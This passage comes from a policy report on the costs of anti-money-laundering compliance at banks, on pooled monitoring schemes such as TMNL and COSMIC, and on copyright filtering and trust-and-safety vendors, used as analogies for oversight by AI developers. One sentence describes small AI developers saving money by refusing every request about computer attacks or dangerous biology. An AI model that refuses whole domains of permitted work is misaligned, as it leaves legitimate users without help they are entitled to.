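| Small community bank B | $101–200 million | $81,447 | 2.4% | 2 |
| Small community bank A | $101–200 million | $42,856 | 1.3% | 10 |
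| Large credit union B | $101–200 million | $72,836 | 1.1% | 3 |
| Large credit union A | $101–200 million | $237,134 | 4.9% | 49 |
| Large community bank B | $401–500 million | $92,021 | 0.4% | 51 |
| Large community bank A | $501–600 million | $168,201 | 1.1% | 9 |
| Large bank | $1.1–5 billion | $434,381 | 0.7% | 178 |
| Very large bank B | $51–100 billion | $15 million | 0.7% | 6,757 |
| Very large bank A | $101 billion or more | $21 million | 0.5% | 3,712 |

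The three smallest institutions spent about 2% of operating expenses on compliance, and the three largest spent about 0.6%. Among the institutions in between, size explains very little of the variation in that share.

Large credit union A spent 4.9% of its operating expenses on compliance, while large credit union B, which was about the same size, spent 1.1%. Some of A's customers ran money services businesses, such as check cashers and firms that send money abroad, which handle a lot of cash. A filed 17,691 cash reports, and B filed 42. The reports cost A only about $3 each and made up a fifth of its compliance costs, so without them it would still have spent nearly 4% of its operating expenses on compliance. A also paid about $42,000 for independent testing, while B paid less than $2,000.

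Large community bank B had the lowest share in the sample, below even the largest bank's. Most of its suspicious activity reports concerned customers who split up cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 limit, and each took staff less than two hours. Small community bank B filed only two reports, both about possible fraud involving older customers, and spent around 80 hours on each.

On average, customer due diligence accounted for 29% of the cost of compliance and reporting for 28%, nearly all of which was for reporting suspicious activity. The compliance programme accounted for 18%, software and general outside help for 17%, and smaller duties for 9%. Most of the work on suspicious activity consists of dismissing false alarms, as it does for AI developers who review flagged conversations. Large community bank A reviewed about 7,000 alerts, of which 60 warranted an investigation and nine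 warranted a report. Monitoring and investigation made up 83% of the cost of suspicious activity reporting, while writing and filing the reports made up 7%.

Large banks had no clear advantage in checking new customers. The checks cost $7 and $8 per account at the two smallest credit unions, and $6 and $44 at the two largest banks. The compliance programme is more like a fixed cost. It made up 29% and 21% of total compliance costs at the two smallest institutions, but 8% at each of the two largest.

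Small credit union B also spent heavily on manual searches. Its staff looked up every name on FinCEN's lists individually, which took about eight hours a list and accounted for 32% of its compliance spending. Small credit union A used software for the same searches and spent $85 a year. At that price, small credit union B's compliance costs would have been about 1.4% of operating expenses instead of 2%.

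The duty to identify companies' owners, which took effect in May 2018, does not seem to have burdened the smallest banks most. One very large bank spent about $3.7 million preparing for it, or roughly $100 for each of the 36,000 company accounts it opened that year. A small credit union opened one such account and spent less than $100.

GAO did not assess the quality of any bank's programme, so a low cost may mean that a bank does little monitoring. Its estimates also exclude office space and depreciation on computers. The cost advantage of size may shrink among the largest banks. In a 2018 industry survey that GAO summarised, banks with at least $500 billion in assets spent a median of $600 million a year. For a bank with $1 trillion in assets, that would be 0.06% of assets, the same share as at GAO's two small credit unions.

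### What small banks can rent

Ten of the 11 institutions paid for specialised compliance software. Small community bank A spent about $7,200 a year on a program that flags activity outside limits the bank has set. The bank with $1.1–5 billion in assets paid about $33,000 for one that compares each customer's activity with their past behaviour and with similar customers. Small credit union A and very large bank B each spent about 0.16% of their operating expenses on software. They bought very different products, but a small institution could at least find one it could afford.

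Small banks can also outsource their audits. All but the two largest banks paid an outside firm an average of about $14,000 for independent testing. The two largest used their own audit teams, which cost roughly $400,000 and $600,000.

Renting software covers only part of the work, however. Software averaged 16% of anti-money-laundering costs at the ten banks that used it, and most of the remaining cost was staff time. A program can produce alerts, but someone at the bank has to find out whether the money came from a crime or from something ordinary, such as the sale of a car. Unless banks pool that work, each needs people who can do it.

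GAO did not name the software suppliers in its cost figures, so the figures cannot be used to measure how concentrated the market is. But a small bank may depend on one supplier even if many exist. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, note that small banks find it difficult and expensive to change providers of the core software that runs accounts and loans. This gives providers less reason to offer existing customers anything new. Some of GAO's banks also used their core software for anti-money-laundering duties, such as the searches for listed names. A small AI developer that builds its product around one vendor's monitoring could become dependent on that vendor in the same way.

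### Whether the rules changed who competes

About 185 new banks opened in the United States each year from 1960 to 2006. From 2010 to 2024, the average was less than seven. In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Adams and Gramlich (2016) modelled the decision to open a bank using data from 1976 to 2013. They concluded that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, which bankers often blame. The economy was weak, and low interest rates reduced what banks could earn.

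That leaves at most a quarter of the decline for all regulation, and the two economists found regulation's separate effect harder to quantify. In a 2017 survey of 611 community banks that GAO cites, the Bank Secrecy Act accounted for about 22% of compliance costs, more than any other set of rules. If it also accounted for 22% of regulation's effect on new banks, it would explain about 5% of the decline. This is a crude estimate, since the Act was already decades old when the decline began.

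Interest rates later rose above 5% and the economy grew, yet the formation of new banks did not recover. Jones and colleagues therefore looked for a longer-term cause, using annual data from 1960 to 2023. In their model, technology has the largest effect. Online banking lets a large bank reach customers in towns where it has no branch, which leaves fewer customers for a new local bank. The model predicts 182 new banks a year under average conditions. A typical (one-standard-deviation) rise in technology investment lowers that number by 88, a similar rise in new banks' opening capital lowers it by 57, and one in the number of pages of federal regulation lowers it by 34.

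For 2023, the model predicts 16 new banks, and nine opened. Lowering both regulatory measures by one standard deviation would add 13 banks a year according to one passage of the article, and five or six according to its conclusion. Either way, the total stays far below 185. But the page count covers rules for every industry. Technology investment has also grown for sixty years, and with only 64 years of data, the model cannot easily separate its effect from those of other long trends, including any steady growth in what examiners expect of banks.

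Neither study separates money-laundering rules from other rules. Dolar and Shughart (2007), in *The wealth effects of the USA Patriot Act*, tried to do so with more than 150,000 observations from across the country, and found that the Act's money-laundering provisions burdened smaller institutions more. Dolar and Shughart (2012), in *The USA Patriot Act's differential impact on large and small banks*, then studied banks that did much of their business in Californian counties at high risk of money laundering. Before the Act, overhead relative to earning assets was about 22% lower at banks with $1–10 billion in assets than at those with less than $250 million, and afterwards it was about 35% lower.

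Overhead includes costs such as rent and cash machines, so money-laundering rules may have caused only part of this change. The paper also cites a claim that a compliance officer could cost a bank $500,000 a year, when the average small community bank in its data earned $1.4 million. The two small community banks that GAO studied were about that size, and in 2018 they spent $43,000 and $81,000 on complying with the whole Act.

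*The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026) provides the best evidence on competition. In late 2012, US authorities began to enforce money-laundering rules much more strictly. HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion, and First Bank of Delaware lost its charter. The rules were the same everywhere but mattered more in places with more dirty money. The paper therefore compares counties the White House had designated as centres of drug trafficking with other counties, before and after the change.

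Small banks retreated from the drug-trafficking counties and large banks expanded there, while the total number of branches stayed about the same. The pattern also held in comparisons limited to neighbouring counties, or to counties with similar economies and populations. Large banks became entrenched even though small banks could already rent software and hire outside auditors.

Local borrowers do not seem to have suffered. Large banks made 14% more small-business loans that count towards their legal duty to serve local communities, and total lending did not fall relative to other counties. The number of small businesses and house prices both rose. Ağca and colleagues suggest that some of the small banks that withdrew may have had weaker compliance systems or been worse at lending. However, comparing counties cannot reveal harm that small banks suffered equally everywhere. The paper also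 probably overstates the usual gap in compliance costs. It cites a LexisNexis survey for average costs of 0.83% of assets at small banks and 0.08% at large ones, but GAO reports both figures as the upper ends of the survey's ranges.

### Customers whom banks turn away

A bank can also save money by refusing customers who are expensive to monitor. All but the largest of the 11 banks GAO studied limited their products, customers or locations for this reason. At least six refused accounts to money services businesses, and five either had no online banking or didn't let customers open accounts online. One small community bank decided against a branch near a college because it would have had to monitor many international students.

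In an earlier national survey, GAO estimated that from 2014 to 2016, between 22% and 43% of banks had accounts for money transmitters, firms that send money for customers. About a third of these banks limited the number of such accounts. The reason they gave most often was that rising compliance costs had made the accounts unprofitable, although GAO cautioned that these answers may not apply to banks in general.

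The south-west border region has more cash businesses and a higher risk of money laundering than most of the country. An estimated 80% of banks there had closed accounts over money-laundering concerns, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Urges Regulators to Review Effects of BSA/AML Regulations* (2018). Branches in the region also filed more than twice as many suspicious activity reports as those in other high-risk areas. The 80% figure counts banks that closed at least one account for this reason, so it does not measure how many customers lost accounts. Some of those customers may well have been laundering money, in which case the rules worked as Congress intended.

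It is unclear who serves the honest customers afterwards. Some may go to a specialist like large credit union A, which charged its money services businesses a monthly fee to cover part of the monitoring. It processed cash reports for about $3 each, the lowest cost in the sample, compared with $4 at the largest bank. A small institution can evidently reach large scale in one risky line of business. Other customers may go to large banks, which have better compliance systems and perhaps less fear of prosecution. In 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that it was difficult to prosecute large financial institutions criminally because of the possible damage to the economy. But Ağca and colleagues found no sign that cash-heavy firms drove the growth of small businesses in the counties where large banks expanded.

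Small AI developers without a vetting team can save money as these banks do, by refusing every request about computer attacks or dangerous biology.

### The reforms of 2026

Banks' trade associations have long asked for higher thresholds for reporting cash transactions and suspicious activity. Doubling both thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018, according to a FinCEN analysis that GAO cites. The savings would probably be small. Cash reports account for about 3% of the average compliance bill, so filing 65% fewer would save about 2%. Filing fewer suspicious activity reports would save another 5% at most, and much less if banks still had to investigate the same alerts. Law enforcement agencies worry that they would lose useful information.

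On 7 April 2026 FinCEN proposed new rules that would change how regulators judge banks' compliance programmes. A programme could be effective without stopping every minor misuse. Bank regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before taking major action, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* explains that a bank with a properly established programme would face enforcement only for a significant or systemic failure to maintain it.

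The proposal replaces one from 2024 that FinCEN never finalised, and is partly meant to implement a law modernising the Act, according to Paul Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. Three bank regulators issued matching proposals, but the Federal Reserve did not join them, as Mondaq's *Modernizing AML/CFT* notes. FinCEN had not issued a final rule by 10 September, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advertised a seminar on preparing for one. Banks would have 12 months to adapt once the rule was final. The change could make banks less afraid of keeping risky but honest customers. It would do less to reduce the fixed cost of a programme, since every bank would still have to set one up.

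FinCEN also relaxed customer due diligence in 2026, so banks no longer have to collect ownership information each time an existing company customer opens another account. On 17 November, FinCEN proposed writing this relief into its rules, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026). The proposal would also stop banks from relying on individual taxpayer identification numbers, which people without a Social Security number use to pay tax. This could make it harder for some immigrants to open an account. In November, FinCEN also withdrew a 2020 plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border payments, as Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports.

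In August, FinCEN permanently exempted American businesses from disclosing their true owners to it. *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that banks had hoped to use the resulting database for their own checks. Small banks could have shared that database with large ones, but each bank must still find out for itself who owns its business customers. Opening a business account took the banks in GAO's study more than an hour on average, about twice as long as a personal one, often because staff had to collect ownership information.

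## Banks that pooled their monitoring

US banks monitor their customers separately, and even the smallest has to pay someone to investigate alerts. On 10 July 2020 the Dutch banks ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to do part of this work together. TMNL searched their combined payment records for signs of money laundering. Four years later the banks decided to close it because it did not fit a new EU law.

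### What five banks could see together

Launderers can spread a chain of payments over several banks so that no single bank sees much of it. For example, a shop might deposit a lot of cash at bank A and pay a wholesaler at bank B. The wholesaler then pays a transport firm at bank C, which sends the money to a company abroad. Each bank sees a business paying an ordinary bill. Only someone with all three sets of records can see that the same sum passed through three firms in two days. DNB, the Dutch central bank, supported TMNL for this reason, though it was not a partner.

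The idea came out of roundtables that the central bank hosted in 2017 and 2018, according to Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020). The banks then tested it by putting a year's transactions on a system at one of the five. *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring* (Couvée, 2020) reports that they found criminal schemes none of them had known about, including plots to smuggle cocaine through companies that import fruit and vegetables from Latin America. The Dutch financial intelligence unit, which receives banks' reports of unusual payments, considered the reports from a pilot very useful, according to finance ministry notes published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate. Neither account gives the number of cases, so the trial is good evidence that pooling can reveal new schemes, but it doesn't show how often.

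Together the five banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Comsure's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light* (2020). TMNL started with business customers and produced its first alerts in March 2021. A payment record normally had about 80 data fields, and the banks replaced identifying details with codes before sharing it.

Under the original plan, when TMNL flagged a chain of payments, each bank in the chain would get an alert about only its own customer. The bank would investigate alone, decide whether to file a report, and not tell TMNL what it had found. This would protect customers' privacy and reduce the risk of tipping off a suspect. But TMNL would not learn from the banks which of its alerts were right, and a monitoring system needs that information to improve.

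TMNL had its own office, staff and computers, and Couvée put the investment at tens of millions of euros. Dutch law did not let the banks outsource transaction monitoring, so each paid for TMNL on top of running its own system. Most banks' systems used fixed rules, and about 95% of their alerts were false, so staff reviewed about 20 alerts to find one suspicious payment. If only half of the pooled alerts were false, staff would review two, but a bank would save the other 18 reviews only if it could switch off its old rules.

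### The privacy objections

The banks also wanted to pool private customers' payments, which required a new law. In January 2021 the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on bills, called the scale of the plan unprecedented and recommended dropping it. The Council did not think the government had shown that the plan was necessary or proportionate. Payment records can reveal a person's memberships, relationships and fines, even when a code replaces the name.

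The banks offered to leave out payments of less than €100 between private individuals, which they estimated at 5% of all transactions. For payments between a business and an individual, which made up 60–70% of the total, they would record three data fields about the individual instead of the usual 80 or so. If those three were the only fields left in each of these records, the offer would have removed about two-thirds of the data. But the pool would still have included 95% of payments, and ministry officials doubted that the offer would satisfy the Council.

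The ministry also asked the banks about pooling only high-risk customers' payments. The banks replied that the purpose was to find unusual patterns among customers who looked ordinary, which convinced the officials. If banks correctly rated half of all launderers as high-risk, and the ratings were independent, all three firms in the chain from shop to transport firm would be in the pool only one time in eight.

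Officials also had doubts about TMNL's existing work. Some payments that businesses receive from private individuals reveal a person's health, religion or political views. The banks relied on a clause of EU privacy law that permits processing for a "legitimate interest", but the officials noted that this clause does not cover such sensitive data. In September 2021 the Dutch privacy regulator told the banks' association that it saw no reason to intervene for the moment, but it gave no formal approval. In January 2023 the regulator's chair called the bill unlawful and beyond repair, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Aangepaste brief AML-pakket* (2024). Parliament then set the bill aside for the next government.

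Some critics seem to have confused the bill with TMNL's actual work. ACG International's *Joint Approach To Money Laundering By Dutch Banks Under Fire!* (2024) claims that the banks were already sharing transactions over €100. That threshold comes from the banks' proposal for the bill, and the ministry's notes from April 2022 describe monitoring only business customers.

### The EU law that ended it

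The EU rule that TMNL conflicted with began partly as a proposal by the Netherlands, Germany and Denmark to let each member state decide whether banks could pool data. The European Parliament and the Commission would accept pooling only if the same rule applied directly in every country. Dutch officials disliked this because their own parliament had shelved a similar measure. In December 2023 they still expected the EU rule to let banks monitor transactions jointly without a Dutch law.

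By March 2024 they had concluded that the rule was both broader and narrower than their bill, as the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Aangepaste stukken TK samenloop AML-pakket en wetsvoorstel PvA witwassen* (2024) shows. It covers every business with anti-money-laundering duties, including notaries and estate agents, and not only banks. But it does not let them share every customer's transactions. The text is Article 75 of the new anti-money-laundering regulation, the European Union's *Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing* (2024). Its main conditions are:

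- Members may share information only about customers who present a higher risk, fall into listed categories such as politically exposed persons, or need further checks to establish whether they are high-risk.
- Supervisors must check the partnership's safeguards before it starts work, and members must assess the privacy risks before processing personal data.
- Members may exchange identity details, transactions, risk analyses and suspicions, but they need the financial intelligence unit's agreement to share suspicions already reported to it.
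- Members may share results produced by AI only if people have adequately overseen the process.
- Each member must make its own assessment before it turns a customer away, and remains responsible for complying with the law.

How much pooling this permits depends largely on which customers "need further checks". A broad reading of that phrase might include many companies that look ordinary, while a strict one would exclude most of the customers TMNL was designed to find.

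In July 2024 the five banks concluded that TMNL's model was incompatible with the regulation and decided to wind it down while looking for one that complied (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). The financial intelligence unit called the decision "premature" (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Dutch FIU laments 'premature' wind down of TMNL*). The criticism had some merit, since Article 75 does not apply until 10 July 2027. But the banks would have had to keep paying for a system they expected to rebuild or abandon within three years, and the Dutch bill that might have expanded it had stalled.

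Nothing comparable has replaced TMNL. The finance ministry preferred to keep only the bill's limit on cash payments and leave its other measures until the EU rules were introduced. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgang nieuwe anti-witwasaanpak* (2025) describes a pilot in which European financial intelligence units and several banks exchange information about specific cases under existing law. The pilot can help with a known suspect, but it does not search billions of payments for unknown ones.

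Banks that want to try again will get detailed guidance late. The EDPB, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, is writing guidelines on Article 75 with the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority. They plan to consult on a draft in the first half of 2027, months before the rule applies.

### Invidem and COSMIC

Nordic banks and Singapore's central bank set up shared services that handled less sensitive or more limited information.

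| | TMNL | Invidem | COSMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Five Dutch banks | Six large Nordic banks | Singapore's central bank, with six large banks |
| Owner | The founding banks | The founding banks | The central bank |
| What banks shared or bought | Business customers' payment records | Checked background information on companies | Details of customers with warning signs |
| Access for other banks | Could join | Would be able to buy the data | Only "major banks" in the next expansion |
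| Status | Closure decided in July 2024 | In use in 2022, later record unclear | Expanding in 2026 |

Danske Bank, Nordea, SEB, Handelsbanken, Swedbank and Norway's DNB Bank founded Invidem in 2019 to check corporate customers' background information once, so that a company would not have to send the same documents to every bank. Invidem collected data from company registries, stock exchanges and the companies themselves, then sold the results to banks, according to BIIA's *Nordic banks agreement on one KYC standard a unique advantage*. "KYC" stands for "know your customer", the banks' term for these checks.

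The founders are competitors, so they needed approval under EU merger rules. Nordea's *The collaboration of six Nordic banks results in a joint KYC company* (2019) announced that the European Commission received their application on 17 May 2019 and had given permission by 5 July. The process took only seven weeks, whereas AI developers who want to share safety work face uncertainty under American antitrust law.

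Agreeing on what information a bank needs about a customer was harder. Vixio's *KYC Utilities*, published in March 2022, described standardising this information as costly and difficult. It also cited a calculation by the consultancy Capgemini that shared records could cut the cost of collecting the data by up to half, but called such estimates tenuous. Invidem's later history is poorly documented, so it provides little evidence about whether the savings justified the investment.

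COSMIC has lasted, and it had a clear legal basis from the start. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, developed it with DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered. It launched the platform on 1 April 2024, the day the law permitting banks to exchange customer information took effect, according to Singapore Law Watch's *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched*. Banks may share information only about customers whose behaviour raises enough warning signs, according to *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*, from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. The platform initially covered three risks in commercial banking: misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance, and funding for weapons of mass destruction.

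Participating banks have since filed more reports and closed a "significant number" of suspicious accounts, according to Fintech News Singapore. Without figures, readers cannot tell how many of those accounts belonged to criminals. But the authority was satisfied enough to plan more risk areas and more members over two years, as Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) reports. The new members will also be major banks, so small banks will have to wait to join.

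COSMIC's cautious design makes it less powerful than TMNL was meant to be. A bank has to suspect a customer before it can ask other banks about them, so it may never ask about a chain of companies that all look ordinary. Article 75 has a similar weakness, although Bank of Cyprus' *EU Article 75* notes that the article isn't designed around a specific platform like Singapore's.

### Liability, duplicate work and cost

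Before COSMIC opened, Singapore's legislators had settled what banks could share. The Dutch banks invested first and expected a law to follow, which put their investment at risk when parliament and the EU chose a different approach. Dutch officials knew of no other country where such a scheme was entirely private, with no formal government role. A public owner might have made TMNL easier to defend, and the officials considered a public-private version.

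Even a lawful utility saves its members little if each member remains liable for everything the utility misses. In July 2026 the Dutch central bank fined ABN AMRO €8.5 million for serious failures in monitoring some high-risk customers between September 2023 and September 2024, according to MLex's *ABN Amro fined by Dutch central bank over anti-money laundering compliance failures* (2026). ABN AMRO had co-founded TMNL but was still responsible for its own controls. A bank in that position has good reason to keep running its own system alongside the shared one.

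Joining a pool can raise a developer's costs if it also keeps running its own oversight. In the earlier invented example, an AI developer with $500 million in revenue would pay 7.6% of it for both its own oversight and membership in a pool of ten, compared with 6.5% for its own oversight alone. The pool may still be worth joining for what it detects, but it no longer helps a small developer afford oversight.

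How members split the cost also affects who can join. Invidem's six founders invested equal amounts, according to Nordea's *The collaboration of six Nordic banks results in a joint KYC company*. That is reasonable for six large banks, but a small bank could not afford the same share. Selling data to non-members, as Invidem planned, suits small banks better, although the founders still control the prices and the standard.

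A pool may leave the small firms outside it worse off than if it did not exist. The Council of State warned that launderers could avoid TMNL by using a bank that did not belong to it. Banks outside TMNL would then have more criminals among their customers and less information to catch them with. If the largest AI developers shared warnings only with each other, people they banned might likewise move to smaller developers.

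From July 2027, EU banks will be able to outsource transaction monitoring, which removes one legal reason for the duplicate work. According to Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025), the banks will remain liable and must still set the criteria for detecting suspicious payments, decide which customers to accept and, in most cases, report suspicions themselves. Several small banks could presumably hire the same company to run their monitoring, as long as it combined their records only where Article 75 allows. Each bank would still need staff who understood the monitoring well enough to take responsibility for it.

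## Copyright filters and the market for content moderation services

Websites that host other people's videos and music have long been able to hire an outside company to run their monitoring, as EU banks may do from 2027. The websites look for songs and films that users upload without permission. YouTube, the largest of them, built its own system. Many others rent one from Audible Magic, an American company.

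### How Content ID works

YouTube's system, Content ID, dates from 2007. Copyright owners give YouTube reference files, such as recordings, with the title and ownership details, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Software reduces each recording to a fingerprint, a compact record of features such as which frequencies are loudest at each moment. It then fingerprints every new upload and looks for stretches that match. Changing the volume or file format leaves most of the fingerprint intact, so the software can recognise a song playing in the background of a wedding video. When it finds a match, it follows the owner's standing instruction, which may be to block the video, collect its advertising revenue or only track its audience.

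YouTube's Content ID processed 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Copyright owners chose to take the advertising revenue in more than 90% of cases. Uploaders disputed 0.51% of the claims and won about two-thirds of those disputes, or roughly 8.7 million.

By 2018 YouTube had spent more than $100 million on Content ID, including staff and computing, according to Google's *Protecting what we love about the internet*. VentureBeat reported that the total had been $60 million two years earlier, so the system was costing about $20 million a year. Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* later put spending on all its tools for rights holders at "hundreds of millions of dollars".

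YouTube's spending on Content ID brings in revenue as well as protecting the company from lawsuits. YouTube had paid rights holders over $12 billion through Content ID by the end of 2024, and it keeps a share of the advertising revenue from the same videos. A bank, by contrast, earns nothing when its monitoring catches a money launderer. A smaller video site that rents a filter gets the same benefit only if it also has advertisers and licensing deals with the record companies.

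YouTube restricts who can use Content ID, because a false claim can take someone else's income. It had approved 7,626 rights holders by 2025. Of these, 4,454 made claims, and they accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site. Another 295,531 rights holders used an ordinary web form. Google reserves Content ID for owners with complex needs, such as film studios and record labels, and sends smaller creators to service providers that manage claims for them. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, tested the system by uploading several thousand private videos. They judged the technology advanced but criticized the institutional arrangements around it.

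### What Audible Magic charges

Audible Magic also matches fingerprints, but it sells the service to other companies' websites. It publishes prices only for small customers, and the other public figures are old. While preparing the copyright law discussed below, the European Commission estimated that a small site with few transactions could rent a filter from €900 a month, according to CopyBuzz, a website critical of the law. CopyBuzz also quotes *The Limits of Filtering*, a 2017 study by Engstrom and Feamster, which found that medium-sized file-hosting companies paid Audible Magic $10,000 to $25,000 a month. A medium-sized streaming company reported being offered prices of $30,000 to $60,000, according to Techdirt's *There Was Heavy Tech Lobbying On Article 13*.

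At those prices for medium-sized companies, a site with $10 million in annual revenue would pay between 1.2% and 7.2% of that revenue. The upper end is a heavy charge, but the site could never have matched YouTube's spending, which was about twice the site's revenue.

Audible Magic's rented service is also open to more rights holders than Content ID. Audible Magic (2019) reported that more than 140,000 had registered works, from Hollywood studios to songwriters with five tracks, and that any genuine copyright owner could register. Owners have good reason to send their works to each company that runs a filter, so Audible Magic could build a large library without running a popular website.

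Misuse of AI is harder for vendors to detect than copyright infringement, because people who write malware with a chatbot don't send vendors samples of it, as rights holders do with their works. Fingerprinting also finds only copies of known works, and a new fraud may share no text with the last one. Copyright filtering is therefore close to the best case for buying oversight from an outside vendor, and even there the price was high enough to cause a political dispute.

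### The fight over Article 17

Article 17 (Article 13 in the draft) of the EU's 2019 copyright directive made upload sites directly liable for works their users share without permission. A site can avoid liability if it shows that it made "best efforts" to get a licence, to block works owners have identified in advance, and to keep out works it has already removed. It must also remove a work quickly when the owner complains. In practice, a large site cannot do all this without a filter.

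Critics said the law would favour YouTube, which already had a filter, while small sites would have to pay whatever the vendors charged. Techdirt pointed out that Audible Magic lobbied on the draft and stood to gain customers from it. YouTube campaigned against the draft, so it probably did not expect to profit from the law overall. But it objected mainly to the liability, and it could have lost money under the law while its smaller rivals lost more.

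Analysys Mason's *Impact of a content filtering mandate* (2018) modelled the cost of filtering for a start-up with three million users who each upload two items a month. Checking each upload once at €0.04 would cost €240,000 a month, or 4% of the company's assumed revenue of €6 million. Checking a second database at the same price would double the bill. Because the bill grows with every upload, this kind of cost can push up small firms' prices and help a market leader that has a cheaper system of its own. However, the model treats €0.04 as a fixed price, and a customer buying six million checks a month could probably negotiate a lower one.

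The European Commission's *Assessment of the impact of Article 17(6) of Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2024) sets out the final law's exemption for services that have been available in the EU for less than three years and also have annual turnover below €10 million. Services with more than five million unique visitors a month have an extra duty.

| Duty | Exempt service, up to 5 million visitors | Exempt service, over 5 million visitors | Other services |
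|---|---|---|---|
| Try to obtain licences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove works after a complaint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Try to keep removed works from returning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Try to block works identified in advance | No | No | Yes |

Analysys Mason's start-up would not qualify, since its revenue of €72 million a year is more than seven times the limit. A hobbyists' video site with €200,000 in revenue would not qualify either if it were four years old. It could still argue that a costly filter would be disproportionate, because Article 17 takes account of a service's size and the price of the available tools. But the article also holds efforts to block works to "high industry standards of professional diligence", and YouTube's spending helps to set those standards. If courts read the phrase strictly, small sites would have to spend more each time YouTube improved its system.

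### What happened after the law took effect

Most of the large sites already had filters. Brieske and Peukert, in *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?*, collected 514 documents from eight platforms before and after Germany's version of the law took effect in August 2021. All the platforms except Twitter already let owners submit works for automated checks, including Rumble, a smaller YouTube competitor. The platforms changed few of their terms over the following months.

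Wolters Kluwer's *Article 17*, written five years after the directive entered into force, concludes that the law had not led social media platforms to use automated filters more widely. It also finds little wrongful blocking. In the second half of 2023, uploaders used YouTube's fast appeal against blocked videos 94,343 times, out of 1.02 billion claims. About 45% of those appeals failed, which leaves roughly 50,000 wrongly blocked videos, excluding any whose uploaders did not appeal.

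If competitors already had filters, the law cannot have raised their costs by much, so the critics' prediction looks exaggerated for established platforms. It could still be right about new ones, because a study of eight existing platforms leaves out any sites that people decided not to start. Published terms also don't show what a company pays its vendor.

Few services are known to qualify for the exemption. The Commission surveyed the 27 member states in 2024, and of the 23 that replied, only one had identified a qualifying service. France searched for such services and found none. Copyright owners and other groups named six possible cases. Member states nevertheless approved of the exemption, and a few thought it gave start-ups time to grow. Fourteen respondents on the owners' side worried about abuse, such as companies changing their legal form to stay under the limits, but their evidence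 was anecdotal. No upload site answered the survey.

It may be that few start-ups are trying to compete with YouTube, for reasons unrelated to filters, or some may be using the exemption unnoticed, since most countries keep no list. Several countries also adopted the directive years late, which makes it harder to compare outcomes before and after. In May 2026, the Commission opened a review of the whole directive, supported by an outside study (European Commission, *Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules*, 2026).

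### Vendors for the rest of content moderation

Copyright is only part of what platforms call trust and safety, the work of dealing with harmful content and behaviour. *Online Safety Depends on a Growing Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem* (Shulruff, Wright and Lazarus, 2025) divides what vendors sell into identification, tooling and expertise. Identification means deciding whether something breaks a rule. Hive, for example, rents out classifiers for images, video, text and sound, while outsourcing companies such as Accenture and Teleperformance supply human reviewers. Tooling is the software moderators use to work through cases and handle appeals. Expertise includes help writing policies and intelligence on particular threats, such as terrorist groups. ActiveFence, now called Alice, started with threat intelligence and added moderation software.

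*Trust & Safety for Investors* (Bernard, 2024) reports that the consultancy Duco counted 222 companies in this market, about 62 of them software firms with trust and safety as their main business. Duco also estimated the market's value in dollars, but that figure is less firm than the count because it depends on assumptions, which readers can change in a spreadsheet Duco published with it.

Small platforms are more likely than large ones to buy trust-and-safety tools. For *Technology and Trust and Safety*, the British government's technology department (DSIT) commissioned interviews with 26 trust-and-safety leaders. In that sample, 58% of small companies chose outside providers for important tools, while 83% of large ones (five of six) preferred to build their own. Large companies spent between $100 million and $5 billion on trust and safety, and most of the others spent $1 million to $5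 million. Companies counted as small if they had fewer than 200 trust-and-safety staff, but the smallest team had ten, so the interviews missed start-ups where one person does this job part-time.

Vendors have struggled to make a business out of these customers. In the mid-2010s, former employees of large platforms founded start-ups that sold automated detection. Their customers had different rules and formats and wanted custom classifiers, but had little money to pay for them. Each new client therefore added a fixed cost, and most of the start-ups that survived sold themselves to a platform or a later vendor. Twitter bought one of them, Smyte, in 2018 and cut off Smyte's other customers almost at once.

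Language models have improved the economics of content moderation services, because a vendor can give one model each client's rules in plain words instead of training a classifier for every client. Medium-sized clients now provide 41% of outsourced moderation revenue, according to Avasant's *Transforming Trust and Safety Through AI-driven, Scalable, and Resilient Content Operations*. Experienced staff laid off by large platforms in 2022 and 2023 also joined start-ups and vendors, bringing their former employers' methods with them.

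The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to follow set moderation procedures and report on them, but Shulruff and colleagues found that it brought software vendors fewer customers than expected. Most small and medium-sized platforms wanted to file the right paperwork on time, so they hired consultants and accounting firms. An AI law that checks documents more closely than results would probably have the same effect, with small developers spending their limited budgets on reports.

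### Judgement and local knowledge

A vendor can draft a policy, but the platform must decide what to allow, such as whether a joke about a politician's death is acceptable, and answer to users for the decision. A consultant's template makes the job quicker, but much of it will not fit a platform with unusual users, such as a forum for recovering addicts.

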